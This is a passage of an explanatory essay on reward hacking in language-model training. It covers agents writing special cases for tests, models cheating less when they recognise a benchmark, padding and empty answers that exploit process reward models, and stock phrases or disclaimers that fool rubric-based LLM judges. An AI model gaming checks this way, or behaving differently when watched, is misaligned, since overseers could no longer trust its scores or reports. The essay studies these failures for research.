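Wrong code can pass weak tests by accident, so a wrong patch that passes isn't necessarily gaming. Suppose that out of every 100 patches that pass, one games the tests and another 11 are wrong but pass because the tests are weak. An inspector who suspected gaming in every wrong patch that passed would be right only one time in 12. But code often gives more evidence than a pitch does. For example, a line that checks for the exact input of a test has few innocent explanations.

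The distinction between an honest mistake and gaming a test is less clear in training. A wrong patch that passes a weak test earns the same reward as a correct one. If the wrong patch is easier to write, training will tend to favour it, and a model that first wrote such patches by mistake can learn to game the test.

The agents in both studies date from about the end of 2024, and newer ones may make fewer mistakes. Scores on SWE-bench Verified are a poor way to tell whether they do, and OpenAI has stopped reporting them.

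### Rates of gaming in 2026

Newer models still game tests. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) tested leading models on coding and other tasks, and all of them exploited flaws in the tasks' setup. xAI's Grok 4 exploited them most often and the Claude models least often. Reinforcement learning aimed at improving reasoning substantially raised the rate of exploitation.

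Anthropic's results on its own set of impossible coding problems are the nearest equivalent to those of ImpossibleBench. *Reward Hacking*, a third-party summary of the company's system card (a developer's report on its tests of a new model) for Claude Mythos Preview, gives the figures. Mythos Preview, from April 2026, hacked 37.5% of the time with no special instructions and 20.0% when the prompt discouraged hacking. The rates for the earlier Claude Opus 4.6 were 45.0% and 37.5%.

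Developers' reports from the autumn also describe improvements in related behaviour. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Mythos 5.1, published in September, found that the model was less likely than its predecessors to ignore explicit constraints or falsely claim to have finished a task. OpenAI gave its models difficult or impossible tasks to see whether they would go beyond their permitted target. GPT-5.6 Sol did so 48% of the time without its usual safeguards, and GPT-6 Astra never did. An agent can stay within its permitted target and still write a special case for a test, so this result doesn't show that GPT-6 Astra has stopped gaming checks.

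Cursor, which makes AI coding software, measured the problem by its effect on benchmark scores. It ran models on SWE-bench Pro, a more demanding successor to SWE-bench, under both standard and stricter conditions. The stricter conditions lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 by less than one percentage point, Opus 4.8 Max by 14.1 points, and Cursor's own Composer 2.5 by 20.7 points. Cursor concluded that hacking was far more common in newer models, although OpenAI's GPT models generally had smaller gaps. Some of the difference could come from the stricter conditions making honest work harder, but Cursor had little commercial reason to exaggerate a problem that was worst in its own product.

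The lowest recent cheating rate comes from outside tests of Claude Fable 5.2, which Anthropic released in November. In *Fable 5.2 is a Step Change in Situational Awareness*, peralice (2026) ran the model on tasks with tempting shortcuts. It cheated about 10% of the time on average, compared with about 30% for Claude Opus 5.5, the next best model. Almost all of the cheating came from two tasks.

In one task, however, adding a sentence to the prompt that told the model it was taking part in a benchmark cut Fable 5.2's cheating rate from 34% to 7%. The same sentence cut the rate for the previous version, Fable 5.1, only from 57% to 53%. peralice also tried Fable 5.2 on a more ordinary programming task with an exploitable grader, and it cheated there too. These were quick experiments, and peralice calls the findings very tentative. If they hold up, the 10% average may reflect how well the model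 recognises a trap more than how often it games tests in normal use.

Anthropic's own measurements make this a reasonable worry. Its investigators examined Mythos 5.2's internal activity during behavioural tests and found signs in 43% of the transcripts that the model was treating the situation as a test and that this had influenced a real choice. The figure for Opus 5.5 was 36%. cheema (2026), in *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness*, points out that the company says little about how much this awareness changes behaviour, or in which direction.

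## Rewards for single steps of reasoning or action

A unit test runs only after the agent has finished its repair. If the agent took 60 steps and the repair fails, the result doesn't show which step went wrong. Success may also be too rare to learn from. If a task needs ten correct choices in a row, and an untrained agent makes each one correctly half the time, it will succeed about once in 1,024 attempts. Every other attempt gets a reward of zero, including those that went wrong only at the last choice.

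Parr's lecture slides *Shaping* (2024) use the example of training a dog to fetch slippers. An owner who waits for the dog to do the whole task may never get to give it a treat. The owner does better to reward the dog for going into the closet, then for going near the slippers, then for picking them up. AI designers do something similar with step rewards, which are needed more as tasks get longer. *The Horizon Gap* (2026), a survey of agents that work on long tasks, notes that a single reward at the end becomes a sparser and noisier signal for each step as the number of steps increases.

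The drawback is that every step reward is another check to game.

### Paid for progress

Randløv and Alstrøm (1998), in *Learning to Drive a Bicycle Using Reinforcement Learning and Shaping*, trained an agent to balance a bicycle and ride it to a goal. At first they rewarded it for riding toward the goal but did not punish it for riding away. Klassen (2016), in *Policy invariance under reward transformations*, quotes their account that the agent rode in circles around its starting point, with a radius of 20 to 50 metres. On each lap it collected reward while riding toward the goal and received no penalty while riding away.

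A better-known case comes from OpenAI's *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (2016). The boat-racing game CoastRunners awards points for hitting targets along the course, and the researchers assumed that a high score would mean a well-run race. Their agent found a lagoon where it could circle and repeatedly knock over three targets just as they reappeared. The boat caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but the agent still scored 20% more than human players on average.

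DeepMind (2020) accurately describes the targets in CoastRunners as a step reward that changed the best strategy, but this case needs a different remedy from the bicycle case. The bicycle agent had a real goal with a badly designed bonus added to it. In CoastRunners, the score came only from the targets, so no change to the bonus alone could have made the agent finish the race.

### A bonus that cancels around a loop

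Ng, Harada and Russell (1999), in *Policy Invariance Under Reward Transformations*, worked out which bonuses are safe to add. The designer first gives every state $s$ of the task a number $\Phi(s)$, its *potential*, which might be an estimate of how close the agent is to the goal. A move from state $s$ to state $s'$ then earns the bonus

$$F(s, s') = \gamma\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$, the discount factor, is a number up to 1 that makes later rewards count for less. The agent gains when it moves to a more promising state and loses when it moves back.

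A cyclist can ride from A to B to C and then back to A. The potentials of A, B and C are 0, 3 and 6, and $\gamma$ is 1.

| Move | Bonus for progress only | Potential-based bonus |
|---|---|---|
| A to B | 3 | 3 |
| B to C | 3 | 3 |
| C back to A | 0 | −6 |
| Whole lap | 6 | 0 |

If each move also subtracts 1 from the cyclist's reward, a lap gives a net gain of 3 under the first scheme and a net loss of 3 under the second, the same loss as with no bonus.

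The same cancellation happens over a whole attempt. After $T$ moves, the discounted bonuses add up to

$$\gamma^T\Phi(s_T) - \Phi(s_0)$$

because every potential in between appears once with a plus and once with a minus. The starting state $s_0$ is the same whatever the agent does. If the final state has a potential of zero, the bonus therefore changes the total for every strategy by the same amount, and the best strategy stays the best. In effect the bonuses are a loan that the agent repays when it finishes.

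*Automating Potential-based Reward Shaping with Vision Language Model Guidance* (2026) points out that the potential doesn't have to be accurate. A bad one can slow learning, but it can't make going in circles the best strategy if it wasn't already. Wiewiora explains why in *Potential-Based Shaping and Q-Value Initialization are Equivalent*. For several common learning algorithms, these bonuses have the same effect as using the potentials as the learner's first guesses at each state's value.

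Ng and colleagues also proved that any other kind of added bonus can make a worse strategy look best, unless the designer knows more about the task. For example, an agent can't repeatedly collect a one-time bonus for reaching a milestone, but *When LLM Reward Design Fails* (2026) notes that the bonus can still change which route the agent prefers.

The theorem requires the final potential to be zero, which is easy to get wrong when the software stops an attempt after a fixed number of moves. A cyclist stopped at C would keep the 6 points. *On the Sample Efficiency of Abstractions and Potential-Based Reward Shaping* (2024) shows that the agent's total then depends on where it is at the cut-off, which gives it a reason to end somewhere that looks promising. If a model learns the potentials from data, the designers have to force the final one to zero, because training won't necessarily do so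 (*A Unified Framework for Dynamic Reward Shaping in Reinforcement Learning*, 2026).

The theorem also protects only the designers' original main reward, so if that reward is a unit test with a loophole, the loophole remains.

Applying the idea to language models weakens the guarantee further. *TACO* (2026) describes a method for training models to use tools that rewards each step by the change in whether the model would answer correctly if it stopped there. This reward has the right form, but the training procedure rescales rewards across groups of attempts, so the paper presents the theorem as an argument for the design and claims no guarantee for the whole system. Many other systems don't use this form. *Policy-Invariant Reward Shaping from LLM Feedback* (2026) names two, Text2Reward and Eureka, in which a language model writes the rewards and a bad reward can change which strategy is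 best.

### Training a model to judge steps

It is easy to measure how far a bicycle is from its goal, but nobody has a similar measure for a half-finished proof, so developers train a process reward model to judge it. They collect worked solutions, split them into steps and label each step right or wrong. The model then learns to predict the labels.

The labels are expensive to produce. People made all 800,000 labels in PRM800K, a well-known collection. Gao, Xu and colleagues (2024), in *On Designing Effective RL Reward at Training Time for LLM Reasoning*, used a cheaper method. They had a language model finish each partial solution eight times, and labelled the latest step correct if any of the eight attempts reached the right answer.

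This labelling rule is lenient on bad steps. If the model recovers from an error in a step one time in ten, the chance that at least one of eight attempts succeeds is $1 - 0.9^8$, or 57%, so more than half of such steps would be labelled "correct". The process reward model would then learn to give them high scores even before anyone tried to fool it.

Newer methods try to get better labels without paying people. *LeanPRM* (2026) takes them from proofs in Lean, a language that lets a computer check each step. Fan, Cong and colleagues (2026), in *Inducing Process Supervision from Outcome-Only Reinforcement Learning*, used no step labels. Their model marks every step and then gives a verdict on the whole solution, and training rewards it only when the verdict is right. They hope that careful marking leads to better verdicts.

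Much of the interest in process reward models goes back to *Let's Verify Step by Step* (2023), the study behind PRM800K. It compared models trained on labels for each step with models trained only on labels for whole solutions. The step labels gave significantly better results at every amount of training data. The best model reached 78.2% on MATH, a set of competition problems, according to *TextualVerifier* (2025). The study acknowledges that part of the advantage over checking final answers may be specific to MATH, where a solution can easily reach the right answer by bad reasoning. But step labels also beat whole-solution labels that did not give credit for such solutions.

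In that experiment, the process reward model chose the best of many finished solutions, and the model that wrote them had not learned what earned a high score. In reinforcement learning, the model writing the solutions can learn this over thousands of attempts.

### What padding earns

Suppose a model answers a maths problem in three steps and makes a mistake in the second. The process reward model detects the mistake and scores the steps 0.9, 0.1 and 0.9. The model then adds five steps that only restate what it has already written, and each scores 0.95 because nothing in it is false.

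| Answer | Step scores | Sum | Average | Minimum |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Flawed | 0.9, 0.1, 0.9 | 1.9 | 0.63 | 0.1 |
| Flawed and padded | The same, then 0.95 five times | 6.65 | 0.83 | 0.1 |
| Sound | 0.9, 0.8, 0.9 | 2.6 | 0.87 | 0.8 |

If the training procedure adds up the scores, the padded wrong answer earns more than twice as much as the sound one, even though the grader caught the mistake. Averaging the scores puts the sound answer ahead when the padded one has five restatements, but not when it has nine. Padding earns nothing under the minimum rule, as with the median repair.

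Gao and colleagues saw this happen in training. They rewarded a small language model from Alibaba's Qwen family for correct final answers to maths problems, and added the sum of its step scores to the reward. The model began to write more and more steps with less and less in them. Asked for the tenth term of a sequence, it wrote steps such as "Understand pattern" (0.98) and "Establish formula" (0.96), then steps of just one word or an emoji. The step scores totalled 146.42. Some of the later steps scored only about 0.12, but each still raised the total because the scores were added together.

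They also tried two repairs. The first, *Clipping*, subtracts a threshold from every score and sets any positive result to zero, so good steps add nothing to the total and bad ones lower it. With a threshold of 0.9, the flawed answer in the table scores −0.8 with or without padding, and the sound one scores −0.1. The second, *Delta*, gives each step the difference between its score and the next one's, and gives the last step zero. The scores in the middle cancel, as they do with potentials, so the total is the score of the first step. All three answers in the table would get 0.9, and the check on the final answer would have to tell them apart.

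| Reward in training | Accuracy on MATH |
|---|---|
| None (the original model) | 24.9% |
| Final answer only | 30.6% |
| Final answer and summed step scores | 11.2% |
| Final answer and step scores with both repairs | 31.4% |

The 11.2% figure comes from the first of five passes through the training problems, because the model got worse after that. Training with summed step rewards left the model less than half as accurate as it was before training. With both repairs, step rewards raised accuracy by less than one percentage point over checking the final answer, a small gain for the work of building a second model.

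### The minimum rule delays gaming

Cheng and colleagues, who argued for the minimum rule, trained a process reward model on PRM800K and used it to train three Qwen models on about 8,000 maths problems. With summed rewards, training collapsed after 25 updates. By the 80th update, the main model's average score on five benchmarks had fallen from 39.5 before training to about 30. The model drifted toward planning because steps that plan or discuss a problem rarely contain errors and so score well, while calculation steps sometimes go wrong.

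The minimum rule kept training stable for more than 200 updates. On one benchmark, it reached the same accuracy as final-answer rewards with about 30% as many updates, though its final result was only about as good. Cheng and colleagues give an average of 49.3 for step rewards alone and 48.3 for verified final answers alone, but the five scores they list for step rewards also average 48.3.

Then, at about update 270, the model began to exploit the minimum by answering maths problems with "Thank you.", "Happy Birthday." or nothing at all. A minimum penalises the worst step, and an answer with no mathematics has no bad step. The process reward model reads left to right, so its score for a step can't reflect the fact that nothing follows. Something similar happened in every run that relied on step rewards alone.

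The model learned a different trick after a change to another part of the training formula happened to penalise answers with many steps. It put its entire solution into one enormous step, which made step-by-step grading pointless.

Mixing in some verified answers worked best. Cheng and colleagues supplied them for only a tenth of the problems, about 800, and the main model's average rose to 53.3. Nearly all of that gain came from a single benchmark, AMC23, where accuracy rose from 60% to 82.5%. The other two models improved by two or three points. The effect on stability is more convincing than the effect on scores, because a greeting earns no reward on a problem with a known answer, and the model can't distinguish those problems from the rest.

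Hiding the tests stopped agents from writing special cases, but hiding a check helps much less when the system can query it thousands of times. A model in training has no access to the internals of the process reward model, but it still learns where the weaknesses are because each of its attempts receives a score.

Checking final answers doesn't prevent every failure. In one run with doubled step rewards, the model began producing long, repetitive answers that still ended correctly. The answer checker passed them, and training collapsed within five updates.

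### DeepSeek's reasons for giving up

The Chinese company DeepSeek tried process reward models early in the development of R1, its 2025 reasoning model, and abandoned them. *Modeling Authentic Research Trajectories* (2026) summarises the reasons in the R1 paper:

- In general reasoning, it is hard to define what a single step is.
- It is hard to judge whether an intermediate step is correct.
- A model that judges steps "inevitably leads to reward hacking", and keeping it up to date requires a retraining process of its own.

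DeepSeek trained the R1-Zero version by reinforcement learning alone, using simple rules to check the answer and its format. It used a learned reward model for helpfulness elsewhere, and *DeepSeek-R1* (2025) reports that the language model learned to game that reward model too.

The experiments so far support the word "inevitably" only for training that depends on step rewards alone. DeepSeek's attempt came before most of the repairs had been tested at any scale.

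### Where step rewards help

Several results from 2026 favour step rewards, mostly for agents that act over many turns. *Rewarding the Scientific Process* (2026) trained agents to analyse data. With step rewards, they scored 78.7% on one benchmark and 64.8% on another, and beat agents trained only on final results. The agents without step rewards stopped improving after about 200 updates, by which time their attempts had become much less varied.

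*OpenClaw-RL* (2026) builds on RLAnything, an earlier method that outperformed rewards based only on the final outcome for agents that operate graphical interfaces, play text games and write code. At each turn, a process reward model judges the agent's action by what happened next. This partly answers DeepSeek's complaint that intermediate steps are hard to judge. If a command produces an error message, the grader has evidence that came from somewhere other than the agent, which it doesn't have when judging a line of a proof.

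*AttnSR* (2026) uses the model's own internal activity, rather than a separate grader, to estimate which earlier steps influenced the final response. The final result then determines whether those steps gain or lose reward. On ScienceWorld, a simulated science laboratory, this method raised scores throughout training and cut the number of actions by 29.9%. When the researchers varied the design, they found that the benefit came from how they assigned rewards and that accumulating more of them was not enough, which fits the padding example well.

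These methods all tie the step reward to something harder to fake. *VeriGate* (2026) describes final rewards as reliable but sparse, and step rewards as informative but open to gaming. Posterior-GRPO, a coding method included in the survey *Enhancing Large Language Model Reasoning with Reward Models* (2025), makes the reward for reasoning depend on what happens when the code runs. Padding a wrong answer then earns nothing, although padding a right one might still be rewarded.

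*Program Learning with Verifiable Rewards* (2026) replaces the learned grader with short programs that check whether each step's output has the required form. These programs are much harder to fool, but they cover less, because an output can have the right form and still have the wrong content.

### How easily the graders are fooled

*Reward Under Attack* (Tiwari, Tomar and colleagues, 2026) is the most thorough recent test of process reward models. It examined openly available models from the Skywork and Qwen families that score mathematical reasoning.

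The researchers first altered solutions and measured how the scores changed. Rewording a step made almost no difference, as it should. But deleting the question, which left the grader with just the solution, lowered the average score by only 0.07 for Qwen and 0.20 for Skywork. Inserting a false assumption into the reasoning lowered Qwen's score by 0.78 on average, but Skywork's by only 0.15.

Next they searched for strings of text that would raise the scores of flawed solutions. A string of 100 tokens (words or parts of words), often full of connectives such as "Therefore" and "Thus", raised the smaller Skywork model's average from 0.31 to 0.92 on problems not used in the search. The larger Skywork model's average rose only from 0.32 to 0.38, and Qwen's fell. The test used only eight solutions, so the exact figures mean little, but the pattern fits how the models score whole solutions. Skywork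 uses the score of the last step, and the string came at the end. Qwen uses the lowest step score, so added text can't make up for a bad step.

The minimum rule failed in the third test, though. Tiwari and colleagues trained a small language model on problems from AIME, a difficult mathematics competition, with the step scores as its only reward. When Qwen scored the steps, the model reached a perfect score within 100 updates but got every problem wrong. It answered each one with only "Alright, let's solve this problem step by step." The same weakness had produced "Happy Birthday" a year earlier.

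Against the smaller Skywork model, the score rose from about 0.1 to above 0.8, while accuracy never exceeded 4%. The answers were long and elaborate. To find out what the grader was rewarding, the researchers reworded the answers without changing the mathematics. The average score fell from 0.64 to 0.47, compared with 0.25 before training, so about 43% of the improvement had come from style. The rest of the improvement remained after the rewording, but accuracy was so low that it can't have reflected many correct solutions.

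This was a harsh test of the grader, because a model this small can solve hardly any AIME problems and so would have received little reward without gaming, and nothing checked its final answers. A stronger model on easier problems might learn something useful from the same grader before learning to game it, as the model trained by Cheng and colleagues did for 270 updates.

A person who read one of these answers would spot the empty sentence at once, but would have to work through the mathematics to spot the elaborate ones. Padding is even harder to classify, because genuine solutions also include restatement and planning. As a defence, *Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) proposes training the grader against a second model that learns to turn correct steps into convincing wrong ones. This should help with subtle errors, but it is less clear that it would help with "Alright,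 let's solve this problem step by step", which contains no error.

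## Rubric items scored by a language model

Process reward models usually judge work on problems that have a right answer. If a parent writes "My baby has a fever", there is no single right answer to compare the model's reply with, and no program can test the reply. Developers instead write a rubric for the reply, and a language-model judge applies it.

These judges are often too generous, and a model in training can learn to exploit this. In *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) trained a model on medical questions with a weaker judge and examined the rubric items the model had just learned to pass. Late in training, three stronger judges all rejected about 65% of those new passes.

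### From a list of criteria to a score

OpenAI's HealthBench (2025) tests how well models respond in medical conversations. According to *ClinConsensus* (2026), it has 5,000 conversations and 48,562 criteria written by 262 physicians, with a median of 11 criteria per conversation. *OpenAIs HealthBench in Action* (2025) describes the scoring. Each criterion is worth between −10 and +10 points, with negative points for misinformation or harmful suggestions. The score is the sum of the points for every criterion the reply meets, divided by the total positive points available. A negative result counts as zero.

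Suppose a user has woken up with a stiff neck and asks what to do, and the rubric looks like this:

| Criterion | Points |
|---|---|
| Suggests heat and gentle movement | 10 |
| Lists symptoms that need urgent care | 10 |
| Asks about a recent fall or injury | 8 |
| Explains that most stiff necks clear up within days | 7 |
| Advises the user to consult a health professional | 5 |
| Recommends a scan without a reason | −6 |

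The positive points add up to 40. A reply that suggests heat and gentle movement and says the pain should soon pass earns 17 points, or 42.5%. Adding "Please consult a healthcare professional before acting on this advice" raises the score to 55%. The sentence adds 12.5 percentage points on any rubric with the same item and total, whether or not it suits the case. *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* (2026) also describes how boilerplate disclaimers satisfy safety items without real reasoning about safety.

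A stock sentence is more useful to a model than the special case for XIV in a unit test, because it can earn points in thousands of conversations rather than on just one task.

Starace, Jaffe and colleagues (2025), in *PaperBench*, a benchmark from OpenAI, used much longer rubrics. Agents have to replicate 20 machine-learning papers from scratch. Each paper's rubric is a tree that splits the work into smaller and smaller requirements, ending in leaves that the judge marks pass or fail. The 20 trees have 8,316 leaves in total. Every branch gets the weighted average of the scores below it, so a leaf's share of the paper's score is

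$$\prod_{v} \frac{w_v}{\text{total weight of } v \text{ and its siblings}}$$

where $v$ runs over the leaf and every branch above it, up to but not including the root. If a leaf is one of five equal leaves, on one of four equal branches, in a part of the tree that carries 30% of the weight, its share is 0.2 × 0.25 × 0.3, or 1.5%. The benchmark score averages 20 papers, so the leaf carries 0.075% of that.

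Most leaves carry less. If all the leaves for a paper had equal weight, the shares would be as follows.

| Rubric | Leaves | One leaf's share of the paper's score | Share of the benchmark score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Shortest | 69 | 1.4% | 0.072% |
| Average | 416 | 0.24% | 0.012% |
| Longest | 1,963 | 0.05% | 0.0025% |

An agent would need to game about 83 average leaves to raise its benchmark score by one percentage point. Gaming a single leaf is barely worth the effort, but finding a trick that works on a whole type of leaf could be. For 3,674 of the leaves (44%), the judge decides whether the source code appears to implement something correctly. Only 566 (7%) test whether the results match the paper's, though leaves differ in weight.

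As precautions, Starace and colleagues did not show agents the rubric and reran each agent's code on a fresh machine, which makes it harder to pass off typed-in numbers as results. They still could not rule out loopholes in so many criteria.

### Training on rubrics

*Rubrics as Rewards* (Gunjal, Wang and colleagues, 2025) used rubrics to train models as well as to test them. A language model wrote 7 to 20 items for each medical or science question, working from a reference answer. Essential items had a weight of 1, important ones 0.7, optional ones 0.3, and items about avoiding a common pitfall 0.9. The model being trained wrote 16 replies to each question, and GPT-4o-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model, judged them. Training then raised the probability of the replies that scored above the average of the 16.

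Training compares each reply's score with the average for its group, so one item can decide whether a reply becomes more or less likely. If the 16 replies in a group average 0.50, training will make a reply that scores 0.45 less likely. But if the judge wrongly awards that reply another 0.125 for one item, its score rises to 0.575 while the average rises only to about 0.51, and training makes it more likely.

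Gunjal and colleagues combined the items in two ways. One used the weighted sum. In the other, the judge saw the whole list and gave the reply a single mark from 1 to 10. The single mark produced the best results overall.

### New passes that stronger judges reject

Mahmoud and colleagues compared GPT-4o-mini with a more accurate and more expensive judge, GPT-OSS-120B. Every 25 updates, they collected the items that the training judge had failed at the previous checkpoint but now passed. They counted a new pass as wrong if models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic all rejected it.

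| Training judge | Subject | Wrong share of new passes |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 15–21% throughout |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 19–28% throughout |

The better judge made far fewer mistakes, and its error rate did not grow. A pass counted as a mistake only if all three models rejected it, which makes these figures conservative, although the three models could all be wrong in the same way.

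Some of the wrong passes were ordinary errors. Before training began, GPT-4o-mini wrongly passed about 10% of all medical items and 20% of science items, as judged by the majority of the three models. Random errors also explain part of the rise during training, because they make up more of the new passes once real improvement slows down. But random errors alone wouldn't explain why the training judge's scores kept rising sharply while the stronger judges' scores levelled off.

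The researchers sorted 53,447 wrong passes by type. In about a third, the criterion required two things and the reply supplied only one. In others, the judge credited a claim that the reply only implied, or accepted the right topic in place of the specific point. The mix of types barely changed during training, so the model seems to have found more of the judge's existing weaknesses rather than creating new kinds.

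### Full marks for a worse answer

A more accurate judge solves only part of the problem. Mahmoud and colleagues had the three stronger judges compare the original model's replies with those of the medical model trained with GPT-OSS-120B. The judges preferred the trained model on 85.8% of questions when given the rubric, but preferred the original on 78.4% without it. On a seven-point scale, the trained model scored about one point higher for completeness, but 2.9 points lower for conciseness and 0.85 lower for factual correctness.

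The likely reason is that 90.2% of the rubrics' weight rewarded a reply for including something, while only 8.6% depended on avoiding errors or unwanted content. A rubric writer can list the facts that belong in a reply much more easily than all the ways it could mislead or ramble. The trained model satisfied more items of the first type and slightly fewer of the second. Many of those individual passes were probably deserved.

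*Scoring Higher, Answering Worse* (2026) attributes the problem to the weighted sum of rubric scores. A small model trained on summed medical rubrics answered "My baby has a fever" with about 10,900 characters and failed both of the physicians' criteria for the case. One criterion was that the reply should not bury the referral in verbose text.

The researchers also edited the untrained model's replies to 300 clinical cases and measured how the reward changed. Naming a relevant item without analysing it raised the reward by 7.3 points. Deleting the key recommendation lowered it by only 0.9 points, about as much as rewording a reply could change it. A reply could therefore drop the most important advice, mention one more medical term and earn a higher reward. As with padded step rewards, extra material raises the total even when an essential part is wrong.

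Their remedy is to sort the items into two to five groups and apply the all-must-pass rule within each. Each group also has a failure clause, which cancels the group's credit for an error such as delaying urgent care.

| Model | Score on detailed rubrics | Score on physicians' shared criteria |
|---|---|---|
| Untrained | 26.6 | 54.1 |
| Trained on a weighted sum | 32.1 | 26.0 |
| Trained on grouped items | 35.0 | 36.8 |

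The shared criteria, which the researchers kept out of training, test whether a reply gets the main decision right. Grouping recovered over a third of the loss but left the model well below where it started. Cutting the trained model's replies by 42% made no difference, so length was not the main cause of the loss.

Training on summed rubrics doesn't always make answers worse. When two judges compared pieces of writing without a rubric, both almost always preferred the trained model. In science they disagreed: one preferred the untrained model in 1% of pairs, the other in 90%. *Autorubric* (2026) reports that training on short, expert-edited rubrics raised the average score from 0.756 to 0.795 while replies became a third shorter, but the scores come from the same questions used to choose the best version of the model.

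A badly written rubric can also reward a false answer. *ImpossibleRubrics* (2026) tests rubrics written by language models on questions where the evidence does not allow a definite answer. In one example, a reply that invented a probability of 0.0% scored 64 points more than an honest one.

### Credit for missing content

A judge model usually gives a false score by mistake, unlike a corrupt tennis umpire, who enters one on purpose. But the model being trained can learn what causes the mistake.

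*MetaRubric* (Fan and Yoon, 2026) gives the example of a patient who asks how often to have check-ups after a stent operation and whether the schedule varies by region. The rubric required the reply to ask where the patient lived. The reply only noted that guidelines differ between regions, but the judge passed the item.

To find out how common this was, Fan and Yoon took 1,000 replies that had passed an item in training. They used GPT-5.5 to delete everything the item required and leave the generic statements. As a control, GPT-5.5 also made a version of each reply that kept the required content but removed generic statements. Two judges marked both versions.

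| Judge | Still passed without the required content | Still passed without generic statements |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | 82.0% | 93.1% |
| GPT-5.4-mini | 69.8% | 95.0% |

Deleting the content the item was about lowered the pass rate by only 11 and 25 percentage points more than deleting filler did. GPT-5.5 may have left traces of the required content in some replies, so the true rates of undeserved credit could be somewhat lower.

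As a remedy, Fan and Yoon give each item three marks and apply the minimum rule to them. The marks cover whether the reply satisfies the item, whether the required content is there and whether the evidence supports it. A separate small model also has to answer multiple-choice questions about the case using only the reply. Together with changes to the rubrics during training, these measures raised accuracy on the medical benchmark PubMedQA by 6 to 20 percentage points over training with an ordinary judge.

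Zhao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *One Token to Fool LLM-as-a-Judge*, found even cruder failures in a simpler task. Their judges compared a whole answer with a reference answer, without a rubric, and replied yes or no. The researchers noticed the problem when a model in training began to answer with only phrases such as "Solution", and the judge kept accepting them. They then tested ten answers with no real content on many judges. The table gives the share accepted as correct on a mixed set of factual questions.

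| The entire answer | Llama 3 70B | Qwen2.5 72B | GPT-4o | Claude 4 Sonnet |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A colon | 77.2% | 49.2% | 4.7% | 1.0% |
| "Thought process:" | 73.0% | 67.0% | 28.9% | 0.5% |
| "Let's solve this problem step by step." | 59.8% | 70.5% | 23.8% | 4.1% |

The last phrase nearly matches the one that earned perfect scores from a process reward model. Having the judge reason first or taking a majority of several verdicts did not reliably help.

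Zhao and colleagues had more success retraining the judge. They collected 20,000 opening sentences from model-written solutions, labelled them all as wrong answers, and added them to 160,000 ordinary training examples. The smaller of their two retrained judges accepted none of the ten empty answers on the same questions, and its verdicts still agreed closely with people's. The training examples did not include these ten answers, so the judge had learned more than a list of banned phrases. But a human inspector would spot an empty opening immediately, whereas a reply that discusses the right topic and omits the crucial point is much harder to catch.

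### Agreement with experts on items and totals

Judge models tend to agree with experts more closely on a total score than on individual criteria. In *iRULER* (2026), two experienced writing tutors and a judge model marked essays. On a scale where 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is chance agreement, the judge's agreement with the tutors was 0.88 for the total and between 0.53 and 0.73 for individual criteria. The tutors also agreed with each other more closely on the total.

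Errors in opposite directions cancel in a total. If a judge wrongly passes three of 30 equally weighted items and wrongly fails three others, the score is still correct. Gaming produces only wrong passes, so its errors don't cancel. A judge that matches experts well on ordinary replies may therefore give badly inflated totals to a model that was trained against it.

In the available figures, judges grade single items reasonably well but far from perfectly. On PaperBench's leaves, the judge that Starace and colleagues chose scored 0.83 on a measure that combines missed passes and false passes, where random guessing scores 0.49. It cost about $66 per submission, while an expert would need many hours. For testing judges, HealthBench includes 60,896 physician grades on 34 shared criteria, according to *Does the Citation Matter?* (2026). The three judges that Mahmoud and colleagues used scored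 79 to 81 out of 100 for agreement with human graders in medicine and science, about as well as the graders agreed with one another.

Physicians often disagree about whether a reply meets a criterion, which limits how well any judge can do. *Decomposing Physician Disagreement in HealthBench* (2026) left 81.8% of the variation unexplained by its statistical model. *Agreement Without Alignment* (2026) found that clarifying rubrics made judge models agree more with each other but no more with people. Agreement among several judge models is therefore weak evidence that they are right unless someone has also compared them with human graders.

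### Making the items harder to game

One defence is to vary which items count. Yang, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Dropout*, randomly removed items from each rubric at every training step. Without this, the score a stronger judge gave on difficult HealthBench questions peaked at 31.2% after about 240 steps and then declined, while the training judge's score rose to 72%. Removing about half the items raised the stronger judge's average score late in training from 28.2% to 30.1% on these questions, and from 50.4% to 57.4% on science questions.

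These gains are much smaller than the effect of hiding unit tests in ImpossibleBench. An item that is missing at one step comes back at another, so the model still learns how much reward it earns on average. Yang and colleagues show mathematically that dropping items changes only the scale of the average incentive and adds noise that mostly affects replies whose advantage depends on a single item.

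*Chasing the Tail* (Zhang, Wang and colleagues, 2025) focuses on the highest-scoring replies, where it argues that grading errors do the most damage. In its mathematical model, training multiplies the probability of a reply with score $r$ by a factor proportional to $e^{r/\beta}$, where $\beta$ sets how strongly training holds the model to its original behaviour. If $\beta$ is 0.1, the factor for a reply that scores 1.0 is $e^5$, or about 148, times the factor for one that scores 0.5. Training therefore makes a bad reply much more likely if the judge wrongly gives it a top score, while mistakes among low-scoring replies have little effect.

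Their method uses a language model to identify what distinguishes the two best replies under the current rubric, turns the answer into new or sharper criteria, and repeats. In health, models trained on the original rubrics won 21.7% of comparisons with a stronger model, and those trained on the refined rubrics won 34.4%. The refined rubrics also reduced gaming in longer training runs. GPT-4.1 both wrote the rubrics and chose the winners. This was a deliberate simplification, so the results don't show how well the method works when the standards for writing rubrics and choosing winners differ.

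Developers can also add items against particular tricks, but only after someone has noticed them. In early experiments for *Checklists Are Better Than Reward Models For Aligning Language Models* (2025), models sometimes wrote an overview of an answer instead of the answer. The researchers added an item to every checklist, with the maximum weight, requiring the reply to address the request directly and leave out irrelevant material. In a similar case described by Mahmoud and colleagues, He and colleagues (2025) found models adding long evaluations of their own work that could fool the judge, and proposed rubric items to counter this.

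### The case for specific items

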